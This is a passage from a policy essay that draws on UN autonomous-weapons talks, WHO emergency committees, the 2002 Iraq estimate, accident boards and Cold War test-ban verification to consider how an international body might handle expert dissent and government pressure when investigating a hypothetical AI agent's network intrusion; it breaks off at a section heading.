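The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called the report monumental. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, requires human judgment and control, and covers accountability. Austria's delegate was less pleased, saying that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the meeting, also records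 that Russia welcomed the report but said it saw no convincing case for any new restrictions and that each state should decide what form human control takes. A text about human control that both Austria and Russia can endorse leaves a lot open.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reasonably concluded that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The decision on negotiations fell to the convention's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

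In October, 163 states had already voted at the UN for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with five against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) and nine abstaining, including China. This majority had little effect in Geneva. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the presence of observers such as the European Union and civil society groups. The United States then proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

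Delegates at the UN talks on autonomous weapons reached a compromise before dawn on 21 November. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and that disputes over procedure prevented it from reviewing how well countries apply the existing convention. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the text uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

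Any one of the convention's 128 parties could have blocked a stronger text. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that some observers and former officials now want states to consider working outside the convention. Campaigners demanded the same after the Review Conference of December 2021, which also sent the subject back to the experts. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, the Swiss delegation complained at the time that some countries were abusing the consensus rule.

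The reluctant governments did not get everything they wanted. The United States had asked for five years and voluntary guidelines, but it accepted two years and left open whether the guidelines would be voluntary. A vague mandate keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, and the experts can make the rules more precise later.

A vague finding about an incident is much less useful. State A and State B could both accept that the records were "consistent with activity by an automated system", because an agent directed by an intelligence officer would leave such records too. The sentence would be true, but State B's generals would learn nothing from it. It could also mislead them, because they may take nine signatures to mean that the experts have settled something.

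### Divided advice: COVID-19 and mpox

WHO's procedure for declaring a global health emergency doesn't require its experts to agree, because they only advise the Director-General, who makes the decision. Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee of independent experts when an outbreak might be a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk and may need a coordinated response.

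WHO's committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020 and split almost evenly. It was still divided when it met again the next day. By then, WHO had received reports of 584 cases, 575 of them in China, and 17 deaths, all in China. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency and disliked having only two options. The committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency.

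When the committee met again on 30 January, China had more than 7,700 confirmed cases and the virus had spread between people in several other countries. The committee now advised declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so that day. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The eight-day delay may not have mattered much, since the panel also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration. But under this procedure, disagreement within the committee makes inaction more likely unless the official is willing to go further than the committee.

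In 2022 Tedros became the first Director-General to declare an emergency without the committee's backing. Mpox, a disease related to smallpox, had begun to spread in countries where it was previously rare. In June the committee advised against declaring an emergency, though a few members disagreed. It met again on 21 July and could not reach consensus. Tedros declared an emergency two days later and told reporters that nine members had opposed the declaration and six had supported it.

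WHO published the arguments of both groups. Supporters of declaring an emergency thought that the outbreak met the definition and that the world had a chance to contain it early. Opponents pointed out that few people had become seriously ill and that most cases were among men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. Both groups knew of more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, and five deaths. They disagreed about what counts as an emergency and what a declaration would do, and a few more weeks of case reports might not have settled either question.

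Later events did not prove either group right. By the time WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, it had recorded about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. The outbreak had grown much larger since July 2022, but deaths remained rare and most cases were still among men who have sex with men.

An AI incident body could use this procedure for urgent practical steps. If the experts disagreed about whether other copies of the freight agent were dangerous, the UN Secretary-General could warn the twenty countries where the company had sold it. Someone has to decide quickly, and warning them needlessly would probably do less harm than failing to warn them of a real danger. But the procedure is a poor way to decide whether State A's intelligence service gave an order. The Secretary-General would have no more evidence than the experts had, and State A could dismiss the finding as one person's opinion.

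### Recorded dissent: the 2002 estimate on Iraq

American intelligence agencies sometimes issue a joint main judgment and let any agency that disagrees attach its reasons. They did this in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, which they wrote in about three weeks because senators wanted it before voting on whether to authorise a war.

Most of the agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. They believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the evidence for such a programme compelling. It relied on technical experts at the Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges than the other agencies and thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. The Department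 of Energy nevertheless agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

The classified estimate directed readers to the dissent in its main judgments and gave the dissenters' reasons, which anyone with access could check. But the public version, released on 4 October, omitted the State Department's view and said that "all intelligence experts agree" that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. It mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, without identifying those specialists.

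Members of Congress could read the classified version of the estimate in a secure room. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives read beyond the five-page summary. The Senate authorised the war by 77 votes to 23 on 11 October. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and had read the estimate, voted against the war.

The dissent also identified something inspectors could check. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. American investigators later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

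The State Department's bureau was right about Iraq's nuclear programme, but it accepted the majority's mistaken judgment that the country had chemical and biological weapons, so its record does not show that dissenters are usually right. Its dissent was valuable because it gave readers a specific reason to doubt the main judgment before they acted. The handling of that dissent suggests that an incident body should write every public summary itself and put any dissent beside the finding, because a government that wants a particular answer may leave the dissent out.

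### Minority statements after accidents

Accident investigators are a closer comparison because they work out what caused a particular event. In February 2009 an airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. When the US National Transportation Safety Board finished its investigation a year later, its three members all accepted that fatigue had probably impaired the pilots. Two of them left it off the list of contributing factors because they could not establish how much it had affected the flight. The chair, Deborah Hersman, wanted to include it and published her reasons.

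The members disagreed about the standard of proof. Anyone who reads both statements can tell that nobody disputed the evidence of fatigue, and an airline can change its schedules without deciding which member was right. If the members had issued only a list of what they agreed on, readers might have concluded that the pilots were well rested.

A published dissent can also damage the body that issues it. In December 1985 a chartered aircraft taking American soldiers home crashed at Gander, Newfoundland, killing all 256 people on board. In 1988 five members of the Canadian Aviation Safety Board blamed ice on the wings, while four argued that a fire or explosion on board had probably caused the crash. Willard Estey, a retired judge, reviewed the case in 1989 and concluded that the evidence did not support either explanation. The government replaced the board the following year, partly because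 the dispute had destroyed confidence in it.

Ice would point to poor preparation, while an explosion would perhaps point to a bomb. The board would have done better to say that it could not determine the cause and then set out both theories. Under the seven-vote rule, an incident panel that split five to four over State A's role would have to do the same.

Governments can also disagree with investigators. In October 1999 an EgyptAir flight from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. The US board took over the investigation at Egypt's request. In 2002 it concluded that the relief first officer's movements of the controls had caused the crash, but said it had not determined why he made them. Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected the finding and argued that a mechanical failure could explain the dive.

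Under international aviation rules, the investigating country must show a draft report to the other countries involved. It must then either amend the draft in response to their comments or, if they ask, attach the comments to the final report. Egypt could therefore have its objections published with the report but could not stop the report. The American and Egyptian governments both had an interest in the result, since the aircraft was American and the airline belonged to the Egyptian state. Readers can take those interests into account because each position is attributed.

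### One voice or several

State B's generals have little time, and a single agreed finding is easier to act on than a finding followed by an argument. A dissent also gives State A something to quote. In a 2014 survey experiment on environmental policy, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest disagreement among scientists reduced Americans' support for action. If governments react the same way, two dissenters out of nine could greatly weaken the case for acting.

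In a 2020 review of science communication studies, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reports of disagreement among experts tended to reduce trust or belief, while technical uncertainty, such as an error range, usually did not. The studies tested members of the public, not diplomats with specialist staff, but they suggest that an incident body should not present every difference of degree as a split between two camps. If one expert says 70% and another says 80%, the body can simply report a range. A range would be misleading if seven experts think that nobody gave an order and two think that a particular officer did, because no expert holds the view in the middle.

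One argument for making dissent visible is that people feel pressure to conform. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about 37% of the time. When one actor gave the correct answer, participants conformed only about a quarter as often. Investigating an AI agent is much harder than judging lines, and an expert who is unsure of her reading has even more reason to defer to eight confident colleagues.

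Disagreement can also improve the discussion. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave groups of three a hiring decision in which each person had only part of the information. Groups whose members initially disagreed chose the best candidate more often than groups that initially agreed, even when nobody had favoured that candidate at first. Members who disagreed had more reason to share what they knew.

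These experiments support having dissent during discussions, which does not always require publishing it. Too much publicity can discourage dissent. In 1993 the committee that sets American interest rates agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after a delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that its members then became less willing to voice disagreement during discussions. An incident body should therefore keep its discussions private and publish only the final dissent, with reasons.

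Whether to name the dissenters depends on who can dismiss or reappoint them. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in 2017 that an international court cannot fully combine independent judges, reappointment by governments, and public votes. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges, who could serve a second term, had to keep their individual opinions anonymous. The same reasoning applies to experts. A member of the EU's AI panel who dissents by name could lose the chance of another term. A single long term would make it safer to publish names, though it would not protect an expert whose university or employer depends on the government.

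Unanimity protects a finding from selective quotation less than it seems to. In 2002 the American government claimed that the experts agreed by leaving out the dissent from their estimate. State A could likewise leave out any caveat in a unanimous finding. On balance, a majority finding with a short dissent is the better default for an incident body. It loses some clarity, but it lets the Council learn, before it acts, how much the experts disagree and why.

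### What the dissenters disagree about

Before the body publishes a dissent, the chair should find out what kind of disagreement it is. In the freight agent case, the chair could first ask the two dissenters whether they accept the records. If they think someone planted the 01:40 login, they disagree about data, as American and Soviet scientists did over seismic records in 1959. The body should name the disputed record in its report and look for an independent copy. New data can settle this kind of dispute quickly, as it largely did for the WHO committee in January 2020.

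If the dissenters accept the records, the chair should ask for their probabilities. If the seven members in the majority put the chance that nobody gave an order at 75% and the two dissenters put it at 30%, the groups are drawing different inferences from the same evidence, as the agencies did when they argued over the aluminium tubes. Both groups should say which missing evidence would change their minds. If both name the company's internal messages, the Council knows what to demand from State A.

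The dissenters might also put the probability at 75% but refuse to support the finding because they want 95%. They disagree only about the standard of proof, so more analysis of the logs may not help. If the Council has set a threshold in advance, the chair can apply it. Otherwise, the report should give the 75% figure and let the Council decide whether that is enough for the step it is considering. It might be enough to delay a military response but not to clear State A permanently.

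National interest is harder to identify because a member will usually present it as doubt about data, inference or proof. One sign is that the member raises a new objection whenever someone answers the last one, although an honest and careful expert might do the same. Before the members see the evidence, the chair could ask all nine to write down what would convince them that an agent had acted alone, without telling them which state built it. A member who later demands much more proof should have to explain why.

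If the chair accused a member of bad faith, that would start a second dispute that nobody could resolve. It would be better to let the governments object directly, as aviation rules do. State A and State B would each receive the draft and have a fixed time to reply, perhaps two days for an interim finding. The experts would correct any errors and attach each remaining objection under the name of the government that made it. State A's appointee could still write a dissent, but he would have to defend it with evidence.

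## Technical findings between rivals: nuclear test detection and treaty compliance

American and Soviet scientists met three times in 1958 and 1959 to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed at the first two meetings but disagreed at the third, even though both teams had the same leaders there as in 1958. Their problem resembled State B's because a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a distant instrument, just as an attack on a dispatch network can look like an accident.

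### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes the rock outwards on all sides, so when its fastest wave, the P-wave, arrives, the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down. One clear downward first movement therefore rules out an explosion. This "first motion" test was the only one that Western experts trusted at the time, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

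The test fails when the signal is faint, because the ground is always moving slightly and this noise can hide the first movement. Scientists measure an explosion's yield in kilotons (one kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and the size of its seismic signal in magnitude. Each one-unit drop in magnitude means a signal one-tenth the size and roughly ten times as many earthquakes. Detecting smaller explosions therefore requires more stations and means sorting through far more earthquakes.

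### Geneva, 1958

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before the political talks began. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that experts could not solve a political problem, but he agreed in May 1958. The experts' conference ran from 1 July to 21 August. Four Western and four communist countries sent experts, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the conference as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

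US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he did not expect the American scientists to need political guidance. The historian Barth notes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that Washington had nevertheless picked an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, the physicist James Fisk. The Soviet team, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat.

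The experts had records from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons called Rainier. They considered three networks.

| Proposal | Stations | Estimated performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Identifies 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% of 5-kiloton ones and 90% of 20-kiloton ones (a Western estimate) |
| American | About 650 | Identifies 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
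| British | About 170, plus several ships | Recognises about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few as strong as 1 kiloton |

The Soviet scientists apparently spaced their stations to detect the sound of explosions in the air, and relied partly on existing observatories to identify earthquakes. The Americans required five stations to record the first motion of each event, which made their network much denser. They also refused to depend on observatories run entirely by the country under suspicion, because swapping a few wires on a seismograph makes it record upward movement as downward, which would make an explosion look like an earthquake.

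The two teams settled on the British plan, with 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten on ships. The stations would be from 1,000 to more than 3,500 kilometres apart, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like explosions of about 5 kilotons, and said the control body could send inspectors to the site of a suspicious event.

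Choosing a network also meant deciding how much risk to accept. A 5-kiloton threshold might let a country secretly test smaller weapons, and the American government could not decide from physics alone whether that was acceptable. In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein (1966) report that Fisk suggested listing all three networks and what each could do. Fedorov would accept only one. Fisk then tried desperately to find out whether Washington could live with the British plan, got no assurance, and agreed to it anyway.

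Neither team of scientists would tell the other how well its own country could already detect tests. Fedorov once tried to impress the Americans by announcing that the Soviet Union had detected 32 explosions in their current Pacific test series, and he gave the time of each. The Americans had planned 32, but two had failed, so they concluded that he had got the list some other way, perhaps from ships listening to American radio traffic.

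In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed the result, particularly because Soviet experts had agreed to it, and proposed treaty negotiations. The network of about 180 stations became the basis of those negotiations.

### High-altitude tests, summer 1959

The 1958 report had not recommended equipment for detecting explosions at high altitude or in space. By June 1959 the Soviet government had agreed to discuss high-altitude tests but still refused to discuss underground ones, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1959). A working group began work on the high-altitude problem on 22 June and adopted a report on 10 July.

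The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky led the American team. Officials intercepted him during a family road trip and gave him fifteen minutes with the Secretary of State, who did not tell him how much risk or expense the government would accept. His team therefore asked for nearly everything, though none of the detection devices existed yet. Its requests included satellites orbiting the Sun to watch for explosions behind it and a system that would raise no more than one false alarm a century.

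The group considered ten methods and recommended nine. The Soviet team rejected the tenth, a ground radar, because it could serve other purposes. The Americans preferred not to admit that it could detect missile launches. Leaving out the radar opened a gap in coverage between 50 and 100 kilometres up, and a partial one above that. The report mentioned the disagreement about the radar but not the gap. It also left the solar satellites optional and did not discuss how to identify the country responsible for an explosion.

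The Soviet Union accepted the recommendations a month later. The United States did not propose treaty language until April 1961, partly because its agencies could not agree on how much risk was acceptable and few officials wanted to pay for the full system. The experts' agreement had not required either government to spend money or admit foreign personnel.

### The split over the new data

The United States set off several more underground explosions in October 1958. The records suggested that a given yield produced a weaker signal than the Geneva experts had thought, and that noise hid the first motion more often. American diplomats told the Soviets in January 1959 that the network would reach the promised performance at about 20 kilotons, not 5. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton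 explosions.

The Americans had a respectable reason to reopen the question. Fisk told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier records, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. American scientists also proposed remedies in the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, including about 100 seismometers at each station instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions. Soviet diplomats objected that the people who installed and checked the unmanned stations would have opportunities to spy.

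A second working group finally met on 25 November 1959, with Fisk and Fedorov again leading the two teams. The teams fitted different lines relating seismic magnitude to yield for the same explosions. Barth gives their formulas, in which M is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons. The magnitudes in the table are calculated from these formulas.

| | American experts | Soviet experts |
|---|---|---|
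| Formula | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a 20-kiloton explosion | 4.95 | 5.07 |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| Earthquakes a year larger than a 1-kiloton explosion | 25,000 | 7,400, later 3,000 |

The formulas almost agree at 20 kilotons, close to the yield of the largest explosion, but at 1 kiloton they differ by 0.55 in magnitude. Since earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, that difference means about 3.5 times as many earthquakes. It alone would raise the first Soviet count of 7,400 to about 26,000, close to the American figure. The final Soviet figure of 3,000 needed further assumptions.

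The lines differed mainly because the teams kept different data. The Soviets left out the smaller explosions and wanted to leave out readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away. They had some reason to exclude those readings, because a layer deep in the Earth bends seismic waves away from roughly that range, creating a "shadow zone" of faint signals that lower the average. The Americans replied that they used all the valid data, and their statistician accused the Soviets of distorting the numbers.

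The Soviet team also objected that the American seismographs did not match the 1958 specification. In the second week the two teams discovered that the English and Russian versions of the specification differed. The Americans then built a seismograph to match the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma beside one like their own. Signals from a small earthquake arrived within eight hours, and the Soviet-style instrument showed the first motion much less clearly. The Soviet team still insisted that the American data did not count.

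The most damaging idea was that a country could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a very large cavity, where the air would cushion the rock. The American physicist Albert Latter calculated that this could make the signal up to 300 times weaker. Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, helped present the theory and had to admit that his own 1958 calculation ruling out such concealment was wrong. British and American experts had already jointly concluded that the "large hole" required them to re-examine the 1958 network (the State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*). The Soviets eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had proved it would work in practice.

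The group also failed to agree on which events should lead to an inspection, and each side had a fair objection to the other's criteria. The Americans calculated that the Soviet criteria would have classified two American nuclear explosions as earthquakes. Fedorov complained that the American criteria would leave most earthquakes under suspicion.

On 18 December the experts gave up on a joint finding and filed a short procedural report with four annexes. One annex listed equipment improvements that all of them supported, and the other three gave the separate views of the American, British and Soviet teams. The British accepted most of the American conclusions, but not those on magnitude and the number of earthquakes.

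The Soviets accused the Americans of using one-sided material to undermine confidence in the network. Fisk called Fedorov's closing statement "incorrect, distorted, and misleading". Eisenhower blamed "politically guided Soviet experts" in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959).

Later evidence favoured the Soviet optimism about detection, though not every Soviet argument. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s there were approximately zero earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that experts could not tell from a 5-kiloton explosion, whereas Romney had estimated 100 to 500. This came too late for the 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because governments thought they could not monitor underground tests. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three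 decades.

### Why the third meeting failed

Fisk and Fedorov had reached agreement in 1958, so the membership cannot explain the split. The experts could also still agree on technical matters. In 1959 they produced a common list of improvements to the equipment, including one that Latter thought of during the meeting.

The 1958 report had taken on political value only after the experts wrote it. Soviet diplomats treated it as the fixed basis for a treaty, and any downward revision would have strengthened the Western case for more stations or more inspections on Soviet soil. Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet team's conduct that it had instructions not to accept such a revision. The two governments had never agreed on whether new data could change the report.

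The American scientists had no equivalent instructions, but some of their colleagues hoped to use a disagreement. Harold Brown, a member of the team, wrote to the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which opposed a separate test ban. In *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone*, he argued that the split conclusions offered "the best opportunity we may ever have" to show that the network could not control small underground tests. He said he wanted the point publicised because he thought it was true.

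Washington had also never decided how much risk it would accept. If it had set a threshold of, say, 20 kilotons, the experts could have argued about whether the network met it. Instead, every new estimate reopened the question of whether to have a treaty at all. Panofsky told Congress in April 1960 that scientists' uncertainty about small earthquakes in the Soviet Union was larger than the change caused by the new data. He thought the United States had probably made too much of the issue.

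In 1958 and the summer of 1959, by contrast, the experts had little or no data that could embarrass anyone. This suggests that early agreement between rival experts is weak evidence that they will still agree once the facts favour one side.

### Twenty years of trials

In 1976, following a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts for a more modest task: designing a worldwide exchange of seismic data. Governments sent the experts, who worked by consensus. Their mandate excluded the question that had caused the 1959 talks to fail, whether the system could adequately verify a test ban.

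The group then tested its ideas in a 1984 trial, in which 37 countries sent station measurements over the network that weather services use. Some messages went missing. In 1991 the experts ran a larger trial that exchanged full recordings as well as measurements. Four data centres processed the reports and had to reconcile their results. The next design used a single centre. A third trial began in 1995, while governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN adopted in 1996.

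The treaty's seismic network has 170 stations: 50 send data continuously and 120 send it on request. The total is close to the 1958 figure, but by 1996 the experts knew from trials what such a network could do. Those trials prepared a system that detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, but the treaty has still not entered into force because some governments have not ratified it.

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of probably exceeding that limit. The accusation depended partly on geology, because the rock at the main Soviet site transmits seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. Under formulas that Richards and Zavales reprint, a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test has a magnitude of about 6.1, which the Nevada formula would convert to a yield of about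 470 kilotons. American agencies corrected for the difference but argued for years about how large the correction should be.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. Both teams measured the same explosions, whereas in 1959 the two sides had argued from different formulas. The results helped the two governments agree on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty finally entered into force that year.

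### A private commission for compliance

In 1972 the two governments also created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions and suspicions about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and an accompanying agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. Each side appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, who all acted on its instructions. The commission met at least twice a year, and its rules kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

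Most of the public information about the early cases comes from an account that the State Department released in 1978.

| Who raised it | The issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New Soviet silos might hold extra missiles | The Soviets said they were launch-control posts, and the Americans were satisfied by 1977 |
| United States | The Soviets might be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles | The activity stopped soon after the complaint |
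| Soviet Union, before the United States could | The Soviets had not dismantled 41 old launchers on time | The Soviets admitted the delay and finished the work in 1976 |
| Soviet Union | Shelters over American missile silos blocked the view from satellites | The Americans cut the size of the shelters by almost half in 1977 |

These were real settlements, but in each case the facts were visible from satellites, the activity was easy to stop or explain, and neither government wanted to lose the treaties.

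The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside could help to direct a missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviets told the commission that it would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. They also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own radars in Greenland and Britain.

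The commission never settled the question. The Soviet Union let American congressmen visit the radar site in 1987 and stopped construction later that year. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar was a violation and said it had taken the leadership years to establish the truth. The Soviet commissioner in Geneva could hardly have conceded the violation while his government was defending the radar.

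### Did secrecy help?

Defenders of the commission argue that privacy let each government correct a problem without publicly admitting to it. The Soviets, for example, could switch off the air-defence radar without explaining what it had been doing. They evidently valued the privacy, because one of their complaints to the commission was about leaks to the American press.

Critics thought the same privacy protected violators. In 1975 Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the US Navy, accused Secretary of State Henry Kissinger of keeping evidence of Soviet violations from other officials, which Kissinger denied. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger described the commission as a carpet under which Soviet violations had disappeared. A government that has staked its reputation on a treaty has a reason to accept weak explanations in private, and outsiders cannot check whether it has done so.

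Krasnoyarsk did not stay secret, however. The Reagan administration announced its suspicions in January 1984, less than a year after finding the radar, and more than five years of public accusations followed before the Soviets admitted the violation. The radar was too large to alter quietly, and by the time the dispute began the Soviet government had already spent heavily on the building and committed itself to a cover story. Privacy seems to have helped with small problems that a government could easily reverse, but it did little when the government had broken the rule on purpose.

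This suggests setting a time limit on private talks rather than choosing between secrecy and publicity. If State A and State B had such a commission, they could discuss the freight agent in private for perhaps two weeks. If they had not settled the facts by then, each would have to send the Council its evidence and explanation.

### Copying the method for AI

The technical staff behind the planned incident channel between the United States and China could test their methods before an incident occurs. Each side could stage an event for the other to measure, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear tests in 1988. American engineers would run an agent in a closed test network, sometimes ordering it to break in and sometimes letting it choose its own methods. Chinese engineers would receive the records and try to identify the runs in which the break-in was ordered, and then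 the teams would swap roles. Neither government would need to reveal a military system, and each would learn how often the other's methods give the wrong answer.

The experts should leave governments to decide how much error is tolerable, as in the trials after 1976. The two states should also agree in advance how to revise a technical finding. If a rule required the experts to review their methods every year, whichever side the new data favoured, a revision would look less like an attack on an agreement.

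The commission offers a model for the meetings. Regular sessions would let the engineers practise on minor cases, such as an agent that scanned a foreign server without permission. The published record of the 1970s suggests that officials can resolve many minor suspicions without deciding who lied.

### Where the comparison breaks

Governments owned the missiles and radars that the commission discussed, so when the Soviets complained about the shelters over American silos, the US government could change them itself. State A's government, however, would first have to get the freight agent's logs from a company, which might refuse, hire lawyers or discover that it had not kept them. A two-state body for AI would therefore need each government to secure its developers' cooperation beforehand, through law or contract, so that its officials could supply the explanations they promised.

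Software is much easier to copy than a radar. Satellite photographs could show the Soviets dismantling 41 launchers, but no photograph can show that a company has deleted every copy of a model. A freely downloadable model may be running in both countries and in fifty others, so identifying the model would not identify the culprit. A settlement over an AI agent would have to rely on narrower promises that engineers can check, such as blocking it from particular networks or cancelling its passwords.

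The hardest difference to overcome is that no one has an instrument that detects AI incidents the way a seismometer detects nuclear tests. Seismic waves cross borders, so a country can record a rival's test from its own territory without the rival's permission, using an instrument that anyone can check against another. State B's network traces are the nearest equivalent, but the evidence of orders and reasoning stays in State A.

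Even a good method of reading that evidence might not last. The rock under Nevada and Kazakhstan hardly changes, so seismologists could refine their formulas over thirty years of explosions. But AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a technique that reliably tells ordered break-ins from unordered ones for one model may fail on the next. The two countries would have to repeat their trials with every major generation of models and tell the Council which generation their error rates came from.

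## How councils and governments override or close their expert bodies

Suppose the experts find that State A's intelligence service ordered the freight agent into State B's network. State A can dispute the evidence, and its allies can refuse to act on it. If State A is a permanent member of the Security Council, it may also be able to stop the experts from reporting again. The council or government that receives the advice usually chooses the experts, sets their budget, decides what they may examine and whether the public sees their findings, and determines when their mandate ends.

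Openly rejecting a finding does the least damage. On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months. The United States and Britain invaded within two weeks. A council has to be free to ignore its advisers, or the advisers would be making its decisions. Blix's reports stayed on the record, so anyone could later compare them with what the invading armies found. That kind of comparison may be impossible when a government interferes with the experts themselves.

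### Choosing the panel and its questions

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its shock wave becomes opaque and briefly hides the fireball, then cools and lets the light through. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes that turned out to be nuclear tests.

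The main suspects were Israel and South Africa. A confirmed Israeli test would have been very awkward for President Carter, who was facing an election, and could have triggered a 1977 law cutting off American aid to Israel. His science adviser, Frank Press, convened nine scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of them was Wolfgang Panofsky, whose team had asked for satellites to detect nuclear tests in 1959. Press asked the panel to look for evidence of a nuclear explosion and to consider whether the signal could have come from a malfunction or a natural cause.

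The satellite carried two light sensors, and a distant explosion should have affected both consistently. During the second flash, their readings differed from each other in a way they had not in earlier tests. The panel thought this suggested a source near the satellite, perhaps sunlight reflecting off debris from the impact of a small meteoroid. In May 1980 it concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out.

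Other government experts disagreed. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought a nuclear test more likely. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds consistent with an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. Scientists at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory that had helped develop the satellites, also believed the flash was nuclear. Carter had written in his diary in February that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb.

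Critics of the panel said that Press had invited it to find an innocent explanation, and that the meteoroid theory required a very unlikely coincidence. Its defenders replied that the mismatch between the sensors was real and that American aircraft had found no fallout. Richard Garwin, a panel member, still defended its conclusion decades later. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that the underwater sounds, together with radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep, were evidence of a nuclear test. The evidence now seems to favour the critics, but checking for a false alarm was reasonable, and nobody has shown that the panel's members were dishonest.

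The White House's control over publication is harder to defend. In 1980 the White House released a version of the panel's report while most of the opposing work stayed classified, so the public saw the reassuring assessment without the strongest arguments against it. State A could do the same after an AI incident by appointing its own distinguished panel and keeping its intelligence service's doubts secret. A standing body would make this more difficult, but only if its rules set the questions and required it to publish competing government assessments, at least in summary.

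### Dismissing the members during an inquiry

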